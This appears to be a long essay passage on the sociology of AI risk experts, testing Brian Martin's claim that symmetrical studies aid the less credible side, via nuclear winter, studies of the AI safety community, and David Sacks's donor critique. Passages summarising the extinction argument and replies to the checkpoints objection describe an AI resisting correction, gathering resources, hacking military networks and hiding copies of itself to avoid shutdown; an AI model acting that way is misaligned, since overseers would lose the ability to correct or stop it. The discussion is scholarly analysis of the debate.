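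Several readers took "Captives of Controversy" as advice to join the weaker side. Scott and her colleagues did not give that advice, and whether a researcher should declare a side is a separate question.

### Credibility and power

In the three original cases, the side with more scientific standing also had more institutional weight, so the cases cannot show which of the two mattered. Ashmore (1996), in *Ending up on the Wrong Side*, chose examples in which one side had more scientific standing and the other had more institutional weight. In one, a dying smoker sues a tobacco company for not printing health warnings in the 1960s, when he says it should have known the dangers. In the other, an inquiry into a technological disaster hears that the technology's proponents should have known how cold affects a space shuttle's O-rings, the seals that failed when *Challenger* broke up in 1986.

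A sociologist of science would object that the accusers are reading today's knowledge back into the past. Before people established those facts, the evidence was open to more than one reading. The tobacco company and NASA would make the same defence. Ashmore describes how a scholar who starts out as a radical about knowledge ends up supporting the politically "wrong" side, and asks whether she must choose between radicalism about knowledge and radicalism in politics.

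The examples seem to refute the idea that symmetrical study helps underdogs. Martin (1998), in *Captivity and Commitment*, replied that he and his co-authors had never used the word "underdog". They had predicted that a symmetrical study would help the side with less scientific credibility, and a tobacco company has very little credibility on smoking, however rich and powerful it is. Ashmore's smoker therefore fits the prediction.

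Martin's distinction is sound, and it makes the generalisation more worrying, because a symmetrical study can let a wealthy company benefit from a scholar's independence. The distinction is harder to apply to *Challenger*, which Martin does not discuss separately. NASA had great scientific standing, but it had lost the argument about the seals once the shuttle broke up. Whether NASA counts as the less credible side depends on whether one is judging the institution or its claim, and on whether one is judging before or after the accident.

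A real dispute from 1980s Australia tests the distinction better. Large numbers of workers reported pain in their arms, shoulders and necks, which most doctors who wrote about it blamed on repetitive work. A minority of doctors blamed malingering, neurosis or ordinary tiredness. Employers and governments that wanted to pay less compensation had money and power, but medical orthodoxy favoured the workers until about 1988. Martin and Gabriele Bammer hoped to write a symmetrical analysis that would help the workers, whose case had more medical credibility, against their richer opponents.

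In *Repetition Strain Injury in Australia*, Bammer and Martin (1992) applied two sociological frameworks in turn, and each tended to undermine the claim that work had caused a physical injury. An earlier sociologist, Evan Willis, had plainly sympathised with the workers, but people who denied the injury cited him anyway. His work suited them because they were already making a sociological argument, that doctors had gathered varied symptoms into a standard diagnosis and left out details that didn't fit. This case is the best evidence that a symmetrical study helps the less credible side, because Bammer and Martin wanted a different result.

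### The nuclear winter study

Only one of the cases that Martin cites concerns a claim of global catastrophe. In 1982 the atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues then estimated that the smoke would cause severe cooling on land, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich led a companion paper warning that humanity might die out. The scientists behind this idea, known as nuclear winter, had the advantage in journals, prizes and committees. *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 article with Sagan among its authors, lists later assessments by the American National Academy of Sciences and the World Meteorological Organization. The critics had fewer scientific endorsements but more powerful allies, including the US Department of Defense.

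In "Nuclear Winter: Science and Politics" (1988), Martin wrote that he would not judge which side was scientifically correct, and he examined the choices behind the predictions instead. One 100-megaton scenario seemed to imply that 100 bombs on 100 cities would be enough to cause a nuclear winter, but it actually involved 1,000 bombs and the burning of a vast number of cities. The one-dimensional model predicted dramatic cooling over land, and most readers missed the remark that the oceans would soften it. Ehrlich's group raised extinction in their summary and conclusion without discussing it in between.

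Martin explained much of the quarrel by what each side thought it had to prove. The proponents thought they had to show that the worst case was possible. Their critics wanted to know the most likely outcome and expected near certainty before anyone acted on it. A symmetrical study of the AI dispute could examine what each side thinks it has to prove, and the findings would not embarrass either side.

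Martin scrutinized the critics' claims. Russell Seitz, who had accused the researchers of passing off conjecture as fact for political ends, quoted eminent scientists mocking their work. Martin wrote to those scientists. Freeman Dyson denied the quotation, Richard Feynman could not remember whether his was exact, and Jonathan Katz confirmed his. Victor Weisskopf thought he might have called the science "unreliable" but did not recall calling it terrible. Martin also found that Turco had wrongly described Seitz as a stock investment consultant.

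The reception still followed the pattern. Martin reports that a prominent critic of nuclear winter welcomed his drafts, while more than one proponent was hostile. This is weak evidence because it rests on a handful of responses to drafts, and the published paper thanks people on both sides, including Turco and Seitz, for valuable comments.

The proponents had other reasons to distrust Martin. He was a physicist who had worked on models of the stratosphere, and before the nuclear winter papers appeared he had argued in *Critique of nuclear extinction* (1982) that there was little or no scientific basis for thinking that nuclear war could kill most or all of the world's people. In 1984 he attacked such beliefs again in the newsletter of Scientists Against Nuclear Arms. Barrie Pittock, Australia's most prominent proponent of the nuclear winter hypothesis, objected to his "emotive terms" in *Comment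 on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"* (1984).

The 1988 paper is not symmetrical throughout. Martin suggests that Tasmania might survive because of its southern position, hydropower and large flocks of sheep. He is arguing that the extinction claim is weak, whereas a symmetrical study would only have explained why people believed it. He also says he examined the proponents more closely because they had more credibility, and any study that does this will probably please their critics. His paper remains a useful precedent for AI, but the hostility he met may have been a response to his disagreement and his choice of target. He ended by warning that the political uses of nuclear winter would not make the cold and dark any less real.

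### Applying the prediction to AI

In the mid-2010s, many of the best-known people warning of AI catastrophe came from outside mainstream AI research. Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, was a philosopher, and MIRI was a small non-profit. A few established computer scientists, such as Stuart Russell, shared their concern, but many AI researchers thought it far-fetched, and those researchers had the professorships and the field's journals. If the generalisation holds, a symmetrical study at that time would have helped the people giving the warnings. It would have examined why AI researchers were so confident as well as why Bostrom was worried. It might have found, for example, that researchers had a professional interest in their field's reputation, which would have given MIRI good reason to circulate the study.

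By 2023 the signers included Hinton and Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and Altman, the head of a leading company. The same kind of study should now help the doubters, because the people giving the warnings have more authority to lose. A sociologist who did her fieldwork in 2015 and published in 2024 could find that the side she had expected to please now resented her, although her method had not changed.

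The doubters include critical scholars, who have neither Hinton's scientific standing nor a company's money, and Andreessen, who has plenty of money but little standing as a scientist. Both could use her study. She might try to expose the influence of rich technology companies and end up giving a rich investor an argument against regulating them, which is close to what Ashmore feared over tobacco. Finding out whether anyone has used studies of AI experts this way requires checking the record.

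The prediction also varies with the claim. On the harm done by AI agents, the specialists giving the warnings are clearly the more credible side, so a symmetrical study would tend to help those who play down the harm. On extinction, eminent researchers disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the fear. Where neither side is more scientifically credible, the generalisation does not predict which one a symmetrical study would help.

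Credibility also depends on the reader. A minister may take a statement about AI risk more seriously because Hinton, who has won major prizes, signed it, while scholars who distrust technology companies may take it less seriously because Altman did too. Those scholars already doubt the warnings, and a study that treated both sides with equal curiosity might look to them like a favour to the companies. The same study could therefore help the doubters when ministers read it and help the people giving the warnings when these scholars do.

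All of this assumes a study that treats both sides alike. A researcher who traces only the donors behind the warnings will probably help the doubters too, but because she investigated only one side. Bammer and Martin thought that even choosing to analyse the Australian outbreak tended to favour those who doubted the injury. Someone who decides that warnings about AI need a social explanation, and that calm about AI does not, makes a similar choice.

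### What would refute the generalisation

Martin's 1998 reply lists cases that support the idea, citing seven studies in its notes, none of them about AI. Five are by Martin, Richards or Scott, one of them with Bammer, and three of these are the cases that led to the idea. The sixth is the parapsychology study by Collins and Pinch, which the original paper had already used as an illustration. The seventh is David Hess's 1993 book on New Age beliefs and their debunkers. Hess worked with several overlapping boundaries rather than two sides and argued that capture can happen in many ways, so his book complicates the pattern as much as it confirms it. Of the seven, only the study of injured workers began as an attempt to get a different result.

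The published cases are probably a skewed sample as well, because researchers are more likely to write about being caught in a fight than about being ignored by both sides. The climate cases only partly support the prediction. Lawrence Solomon's use of Mike Hulme's work fits it, because Solomon had the weaker scientific case. But many readers of *Watts Up With That*, who were also on the less credible side, rejected Jerome Ravetz's help. His article was hardly a symmetrical study, but their reaction shows that people may refuse an argument that would be useful to them.

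One exception would not refute the claim that symmetrical studies "almost always" help the less credible side. To test it fairly, researchers would collect such studies before anyone knew who had used them. People with no part in the disputes would judge whether each study was symmetrical and which side had more scientific credibility when it was published. The researchers would then trace the studies through campaign literature, court testimony and government papers. If the more credible side used them about as often as its opponents did, the claim would be false. Judging symmetry first would also prevent the move that Scott and colleagues made over laetrile.

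For AI, the most telling counterexample would be a symmetrical study of the warnings since 2023, if the signers circulated the study and the doubters tried to discredit it. It would have to concern a claim on which the signers clearly had the greater scientific standing, such as the one about agents, since a study of the extinction claim would fit the generalisation whichever side it helped. Until someone does such a study, Martin's description of the generalisation as "a fairly reliable starting point" seems about right for the disputes he knew and a little generous for AI.

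## What studies of AI risk experts find, and whether it counts against the warnings

Testing Martin's generalisation on AI requires asking the same questions of people who warn of catastrophe and people who doubt them. Scholars have published several studies of the AI debate, but most examine only the warnings. Such a study can still be accurate about the people it covers. It is less clear what a reader may conclude from it about the danger itself, and the official in the invented case went wrong in drawing that kind of conclusion.

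### The community that grew up around AI safety

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, come closest to what the invented sociologist did. They asked how the AI safety community, the network of people working to reduce the gravest risks of advanced AI, formed and sustains itself. Their introduction follows an imaginary American computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online forums about AI and the future of humanity. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Eventually she realises that the community that influenced these decisions is also influencing journalists and policymakers.

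The researchers studied the community's forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They also describe how money sped up the community's growth. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, committed large sums through the Future Fund, a grant-making body tied to his exchange, FTX. Many of the grants strengthened effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the community survived.

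Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that formed in the early 2000s and drew young people into a new field. Their account is already partly out of date. It explains less about Hinton and Bengio, who were well known for their AI research long before they began warning about its risks.

They say they will not explore parallel communities in depth, such as the AI ethics researchers who study present harms. That is a reasonable limit for a descriptive study, but it means readers can't tell which of the four practices are peculiar to AI safety. Physicists, for example, also recruit students, post papers for their colleagues to read and award one another prizes.

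They don't claim that the warnings are false, but they write that understanding this culture is "crucial to evaluating these claims", which could mean two things. It could mean that readers should know how the experts came to agree before counting their agreement as evidence, which is sensible. Or it could mean that the culture shows whether the claims are true, but it can't show that. When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, none of the three comments objected to the sociology, and one commenter couldn't find the main point.

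### Eighty-one papers and three manifestos

Bareis and colleagues studied papers rather than people. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for articles that combined AI with terms such as "human extinction". From the 233 results, they removed 45 duplicates and the off-topic articles, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one. They included only peer-reviewed work because they expected it to contain the most careful arguments, and because blogs, books and commentaries dominate the wider debate.

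Besides loose definitions of AI, Bareis and his colleagues found many numerical forecasts in their sample. One author argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another puts the chance of human-level AI within the next few years at 5 per cent. Bareis and his colleagues think that such figures look objective and so establish the people who publish them as experts on the future. This is a typical STS finding and probably right, but it would be equally true of well-founded numbers. A weather forecaster also gains authority by saying "70 per cent", and people can find out whether she deserves it by checking how often it rains. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way, which is a better reason to distrust the figures than the fact that they look precise.

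At least one figure in the sample is reassuring. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a certain type of AI system could reduce the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 per cent. If precision lends false authority to warnings, it also lends false authority to this reassurance.

The review also found that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, data and politics that AI depends on. This is an ordinary criticism, because ignoring a possible chip shortage makes a forecast worse no matter who made it.

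The sceptics in the sample got easier treatment. One of them, the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that physical limits and falling research productivity make runaway growth in AI unlikely. Bareis and colleagues present him and a few others as thoughtful exceptions, and don't ask what career or funding interests might lie behind their doubts. Their checklist for readers ends with a question about whether authors or their organisations have an interest in drawing attention to AI, but has no matching question about people who would gain if the public stopped worrying.

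They conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries", a borrowed term for problems it would be nice to have, than to anything policymakers must put first. They base this mainly on criticism of the papers' reasoning, so it is not a debunking inference. But they say earlier that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge them more or less plausible, and 81 papers from before October 2024 are weak support for judging the whole idea implausible. They also admit that the two databases seem to miss some of the scientific views in the field.

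Oldenburg and Papyshev were the most even-handed. They asked the same questions about MIRI's text, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy: what future the writer describes, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how far people can still change the outcome. This put critical scholars, who usually do the questioning, under the same scrutiny. They found that in all three texts the future is fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. MIRI's remedy is an international "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is resistance led by the communities that technology harms.

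They call all three texts deterministic, which seems harsh. MIRI predicts catastrophe if governments don't act, and a doctor who says an untreated infection will kill her patient is not a fatalist. Because they compared the contents of three texts, they also learned nothing about why anyone believes them. They say they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and they suggest interviews.

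They don't use the origins of the warnings to judge whether the warnings are true. They advise governing AI by collecting evidence of actual harm, trying out rules on a small scale and revising them. They answer the objection that nobody can observe some disasters until it is too late by pointing to American nuclear regulators, who learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima. But they concede that an AI catastrophe might leave no second chance, and they don't resolve the problem. Their advice suits the modest claim about AI agents, whose misbehaviour people can record and learn from, but it works against the risk of extinction only if smaller accidents come first.

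### Butler's *Erewhon* and the fear of machines

Heffernan (2024), in *Orga is not Mecha*, reads novels, films and the writings of early computer scientists, and concludes that the fear of superintelligent machines comes from fiction. She traces this fear back to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society becomes afraid that machines will evolve and take over, and destroys everything invented in the previous 271 years. Butler explained that he was playing with a false analogy, but Alan Turing took it seriously. Turing listed the novel in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, and a year later he wrote that people should expect machines to take control in the way Butler described.

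Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park, wrote in the 1960s that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control. He added that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Heffernan writes that its murderous computer, HAL, has inspired AI researchers ever since. She adds that Bostrom and others later took these ideas into universities with money from rich donors, including Musk.

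She also thinks people in the AI industry can't face the damage it does to society and the environment, so they fear a machine instead. She calls this "psychological displacement".

Heffernan doesn't apply the same rule to every belief. She explains belief in climate change by decades of observation and testing, but belief in AI catastrophe by novels, donors and unconscious defences. She also explicitly draws the debunking inference that the other researchers mostly avoid, calling the fear an "irrational anxiety, given that fiction is not science".

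Turing had certainly read Butler. But in the 1951 passage she quotes, he first argues that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and only then mentions Butler's novel as a comparison. These may be poor reasons, but they don't depend on the novel. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Tech Policy Press quotes a similar warning from a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared the "dominance of the machine" because machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". That reason can also be assessed without reference to fiction.

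The psychological explanation comes without evidence about any particular person's mind, and defenders of the warnings could use the same kind of explanation against the critics. They might say that the critics worry about corporations, which are at least familiar, because extinction is too frightening to think about.

One of Heffernan's own examples gives a good reason to set the fiction aside. She discusses *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), a film in which rising seas have flooded New York and robots outlive the human race. She treats the flood as an echo of climate science and the robots as a fairy tale. She is right that scientists have measured the rising seas, but those measurements justify the belief regardless of what the film shows. The film must be equally irrelevant to whether robots could outlive us.

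### The debunking inference, step by step

Heffernan and the official reason in the same way, although she looked at novels and he looked at money. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who warn of AI catastrophe believe in it because of social causes, such as grants, friendships, forums and stories.
2. Those causes would have produced the belief whether or not the danger was real.
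3. So the belief lacks support.

The first premise is usually true, because almost every belief has social causes. But the argument works only if social causes are the only ones, and Freedman's objection to Bloor gives reason to doubt that. Ahmed and colleagues found many ways that people could pick up the belief from friends, but one of their four sites was research papers, which contain arguments and experimental results.

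A critic has to defend the second premise separately for each cause. Suppose a donor pays only researchers who are already worried about AI. The number of worried researchers will grow whether or not there is any danger, so an outsider can learn very little from it. A prize for the best essay on why AI is dangerous has the same effect, but a prize for changing the judges' minds in either direction does not, because strong evidence of safety could win it.

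Even if both premises hold, they would show only that the experts' belief is no evidence for the claim, which is weaker than the argument's conclusion. The claim could still be true, or have plenty of other support. Philosophers call the cruder version of the argument, which concludes that the belief is false, the genetic fallacy.

Anyone can examine an argument without knowing who funded it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual case for extinction in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. An AI that can improve itself may quickly become far more capable than people. When people notice it doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists, and by then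 they are too weak to stop it. Thorstad disputes the self-improvement step because hardware and research both run into diminishing returns. He may be right, regardless of who funded Bostrom.

A sceptic can in principle repeat an experiment, but companies keep some of their most advanced models to themselves. Outsiders then have to take a company's word for how a model behaved in a test, so the company's interests are relevant to whether they should believe it.

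Doubts about AI risk have social causes too. Nick Clegg was president of global affairs at Meta, a company that builds AI, when he said that the current problems with AI deserved full attention. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives have typically played risks down. According to Heffernan, IBM withdrew its support for *2001* when it heard what HAL was going to do. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) attributes the strong claims that AI researchers have made since the field's early days to vague theory, worldviews and opportunism, and these explain optimistic predictions as easily as frightening ones.

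Scholars who study AI risk experts have interests too. Bareis and colleagues drew on technology assessment, a field that studies the consequences of new technology for society, and the German research ministry funded their work. They advise shifting attention to how AI is built into society, which would give their own field more to do. That is no reason to reject their review. If social causes were enough to discredit a belief, they would discredit both the warnings and the doubts. But AI either could or could not cause a catastrophe, so a method that refutes both answers must be flawed.

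Stories and donations can also lead people to the truth. Arthur C. Clarke, who co-wrote the script of *2001* with Kubrick, said a major influence on him was a 1931 book about space travel that included a fictional account of it. Astronauts landed on the Moon a year after the film came out. If a rich man pays for cancer research because he lost a child to the disease, his grief doesn't make the results false. Stories and donations often determine which questions people ask, but the answers still depend on the evidence.

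### When it matters who is speaking

The official relies on the experts' standing instead of checking their arguments, so the sociologist's findings do bear on his decision. A rough calculation shows how much, using illustrative numbers that are not an estimate of any danger from AI.

Suppose that before hearing from any expert, someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a particular catastrophe claim is true, which is odds of 1 to 19. Then a group of eminent researchers issues a warning. He estimates that they would be 60 per cent likely to do this if the claim were true and 6 per cent likely if it were false, so the warning is ten times as likely if the claim is true. Multiplying his odds by ten gives 10 to 19, a probability of about 34 per cent.

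Now he reads the sociologist, who has shown that donors, friendships and the wish for attention might well have produced the warning anyway. He raises his estimate of the chance of hearing it if the claim is false from 6 per cent to 30. The warning is now only twice as likely if the claim is true, so the odds are 2 to 19 and the probability is about 10 per cent. If he decides that the researchers would have issued the warning just as readily either way, the factor is 1 and he returns to his original 5 per cent, not to zero. To go below 5 per cent, he would have to think that experts are more likely to warn of a danger when it is not real, and a study of their donors is unlikely to show that.

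The drop from 34 to 10 is large and could reasonably change his plans, but it gives him no grounds for dismissing the warnings. Whether a 5 or 10 per cent chance of catastrophe justifies paying for safety tests depends on what the tests cost and how well they work, and the sociologist studied neither.

Few people form an opinion about AI catastrophe without any influence from experts. If his original 5 per cent came from newspaper articles quoting the same researchers, it already reflected their testimony, and her study gives him reason to go below it.

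The weight of expert warnings also depends on whether the experts reached their conclusions independently. If two of them did, and each warning deserved a factor of ten, the odds would be 100 to 19, or about 84 per cent. If the second was only repeating the first, the probability would stay at 34 per cent. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem of their own, apart from academia. People who read the same forums and follow the same career advice provide less evidence than the same number of independent experts would. Judging how independent the experts are is probably the best use for a study like that of Ahmed and colleagues, and it doesn't require anyone to think that the community is wrong.

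Knowing where a warning comes from can also make it more credible. Hinton said he left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely, and people rarely quit a job just to repeat a fashionable opinion. A critic could reply that he had little to lose, since he was 75 and already famous. Silence has social causes as well. According to Swoboda and colleagues, whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from reporting safety risks. If that is true, the public heard fewer warnings from inside the company than staff would otherwise have given.

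The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose that another, equally eminent researcher denies the danger, and that this denial is ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The denial cancels a warning with a factor of ten, and the official's estimate returns to 5 per cent. If he then cuts the warning's factor to 2 because he has read about the donors behind it, but leaves the denial's at ten because nobody has studied the doubters, his estimate falls to about 1 per cent. If he had cut both to 2, it would have stayed at 5. The difference comes entirely from the researchers' choice of whom to study. A study of only one side can therefore mislead a careful reader even when everything in it is accurate.

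### Popular arguments against the warnings

Swoboda and colleagues provide some evidence on whether critics of the warnings rely on the debunking inference, which concludes that the warnings are false because of their origins. They searched opinion pieces, interviews and social media for objections to the claim that AI poses an existential risk, and rewrote the three they considered most popular as premises and conclusions. None of the three uses the debunking inference.

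They took on this job because critics of the warnings publish mostly in the media, and few academic papers develop their case. Bareis and colleagues, on the other side, complain that the debate about the warnings takes place largely in blogs and books, so each group seems to think its opponents have avoided peer review.

The distraction argument, the complaint about priorities that Bareis and colleagues also report, holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, such talk does this by attracting hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, allowing companies to frame the debate around the future, and leading politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. They find little support for the argument. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and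 the worry, and they note that executives dominate policy discussions in many industries because they already have power and money.

The two groups of researchers also disagree about what can be learned from SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of AI models. Bareis and colleagues use it to show that the language of existential risk had entered lawmaking, and they cite critics who think such proposals steered the American debate towards speculative threats. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill in 2024 and signed bills on deepfakes. The veto shows that the bill's supporters lost, but not how much time and attention the bill took up, which is what the distraction argument is about.

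Their other evidence comes from a December 2023 blog post. According to the post, public interest in AI ethics, judged by Google searches, held steady or grew as fear of extinction spread, and organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding. A sociologist could get much better evidence by tracing grants, staff and parliamentary time over several years. None of the four studies of the AI debate measured these, although the results would be far more useful to the official than a list of donors.

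The argument from human frailty is that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, so if we work on those failings, we have little need to study superintelligence. People who argue this way accept that the danger may be real but propose a different remedy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody can tell which failings matter most without thinking through the worst cases. They add that if every accident counts as a human failing, the premise is true of all technology and useless as a guide to action.

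The checkpoints argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. Steven Pinker says the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Others point out that an AI would depend on people for energy and chips. Swoboda and colleagues respond that a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at almost everything, so it could earn money on financial markets, hack into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to turn it off.

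That reply is weak because it relies mostly on the definition. Bareis and colleagues criticize this habit of imagining AI apart from the physical world it runs on. However clever the machine is, someone has to keep the power stations running, and it would take a separate argument to show that it could do without people. Swoboda and colleagues are more convincing on whether people could stop before anyone builds such a machine. They note that none of the leading laboratories joined the pause that the 2023 open letter called for.

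One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published that letter. The affiliation is only a reason to check their reasoning carefully, though the official might stop reading at that point. Their answer to the distraction argument is fairly good, but much of their answer to the checkpoints argument is not.

They may also have lost something in rewriting the arguments, since they cared more about the logic than about what particular critics meant. In one of their sources for the distraction argument, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questions the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers. She also points out that some of those talking about existential risk had invested heavily in AI companies. The premises include neither point. The one about investment is fair when judging how far to trust an investor, but it gives no reason to reject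 a warning from someone who has invested nothing.

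## Who has used critiques of AI risk experts to dismiss the risk

The invented official has real counterparts, though the best documented one did not rely on a sociologist. In November 2025 David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, used a map of the donors behind AI safety groups to argue that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured.

The importance of a case like this depends on its effects. An official's own writing can show that he cited a critique. Showing that the critique changed policy takes more evidence, such as internal papers or a change of position soon after he read it, because he may have wanted a quotation to support a decision he had already made. Showing that it changed public beliefs would take surveys, preferably ones that compare people who saw the critique with people who didn't. People on every side of the AI dispute tend to treat a citation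 or a donation as proof of influence.

### David Sacks and the donors

Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes a post on X by Sacks, an early PayPal executive who became a venture capitalist. Sacks blamed hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors linked to effective altruism, and called their grants "propaganda money". He cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. He also pointed to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about AI.

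Weiss-Blatt lists hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a few people, including Bankman-Fried, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin. She estimates that they have given more than $1 billion in total, with Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor, and concludes that the movement is top-down.

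Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, told Roytburg that it supported non-partisan work on both AI's enormous potential and its "unprecedented risks". Its statement did not dispute the sums. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected that the map showed hundreds of separate organizations using similar language, and that this is not evidence that anyone coordinates them. He added that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

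Weiss-Blatt's work is not STS, and it does not follow the symmetry rule. She calls the people she studies "doomers", writes a newsletter named *AI Panic*, and maps the funding behind the warnings but not the reassurance. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, complains that a documentary puts the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. She describes Yudkowsky as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction. This argument rests on credentials, so it would work badly against Hinton or Bengio. The scholars Campos and Schiff describe the same donors more mildly in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, as "a philanthropic ecosystem at the forefront of AI". Sacks chose a writer who already agreed with him about the movement, so this is not a case of capture, and it can't show that a symmetrical method leads people to dismiss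 risks.

Weiss-Blatt's total, which she put at $1.6 billion in December 2024, also needs careful reading. About two-fifths of it was a single cryptocurrency donation, which the Future of Life Institute converted into $665 million. The size of that donation is weak evidence of how much the institute has spent on warning people. Roughly another $780 million was Open Philanthropy grants under headings such as "Global Catastrophic Risks", which appears to cover more than AI.

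She also makes arguments unrelated to donors. Several groups proposed banning or restricting AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The lowest of these limits would have covered Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and companies have since trained dozens of models far above it. That is a fair point against the limits, although setting a precautionary limit doesn't mean predicting disaster as soon as someone crosses it. Sacks could have used this argument, but the post Roytburg describes was about the money.

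He is right only if the money reached the public and changed its mind. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), donors spent the past decade mostly trying to persuade elite institutions, and paying people to make videos for a mass audience is a new strategy. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid a YouTuber to make got 1.6 million. Weiss-Blatt found earlier grants for public videos, about $11.8 million from Open Philanthropy to two animation channels, but these make up less than 1 per cent of her total.

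People seem to worry less about existential risk than about job losses and damage to human relationships, according to the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety. A billion-dollar campaign about superintelligent AI would be unlikely to leave people worried mostly about their jobs. The polling that compares China and the United States also gives Sacks little support, because the countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, and the comparison can't show what Americans thought before the donors got involved.

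The map did not form Sacks's opinion of the warnings either, since he had announced three months earlier that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His disagreement was fairly careful. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) explains that he thought no single system looked likely to dominate because five American companies were competing closely, and that he added this could change.

His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do whatever people can. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, places both remarks in the context of the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 that August. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to such critics that the case for caution "isn't about imminence". Sacks had long wanted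 light regulation, and in November the donors gave him another argument for it.

### SB 1047 and the missing citations

The influence of these critiques should be easier to see in a fight over a particular law, because opponents have to give their reasons. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had the support of groups funded by effective altruist donors. The argument about donors predated the fight over the bill. At the end of 2023, Weiss-Blatt wrote that this "influence campaign" might backfire in the coming year.

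Yet her own account does not attribute the bill's defeat to the donors. Academic researchers and start-up founders objected to its strict liability for developers, which they expected to stifle research and open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify). Newsom, as she summarises him, wanted workable rules based on evidence. Someone who accepted every warning about AI could make all of these objections. If legislators or the governor had turned against the bill because of who paid its supporters, she had good reason to say so, though a governor's published reasons are not always his only ones. In 2025 California passed another bill, SB 53, which Obsolete calls the first major American AI safety bill.

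No case has come to light, over SB 1047 or since, of an opponent of AI regulation citing an academic STS study to dismiss the warnings. There could still be such a citation in a lobbyist's letter or written committee testimony, and someone would have to read those documents to be sure. There was also little to cite in 2024. Oldenburg and Papyshev published one year later and Bareis and colleagues two years later, too late to be used against the bill.

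The nearest official parallel is a December 2023 letter from members of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology to NIST, the American standards agency, about its new AI Safety Institute. In extracts published by the Office of Rep. Foushee (2023), a Democrat, the members complain that findings in AI safety research are "often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from answering outside experts' criticism. A hostile reader might draw a similar conclusion from the study of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, which came out later. But the members asked NIST to award its research money transparently and insist on sound methods, which suggests they thought the subject deserved research.

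Two months later, Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of technology, cited the politicians' letter in its advice to NIST. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) describes claims about AI as contested and lacking scientific validity, which is stronger than anything in the sentences Foushee's office quoted. The response treats these doubts as a reason for better research and argues for safety methods that are empirically sound and protect people's rights.

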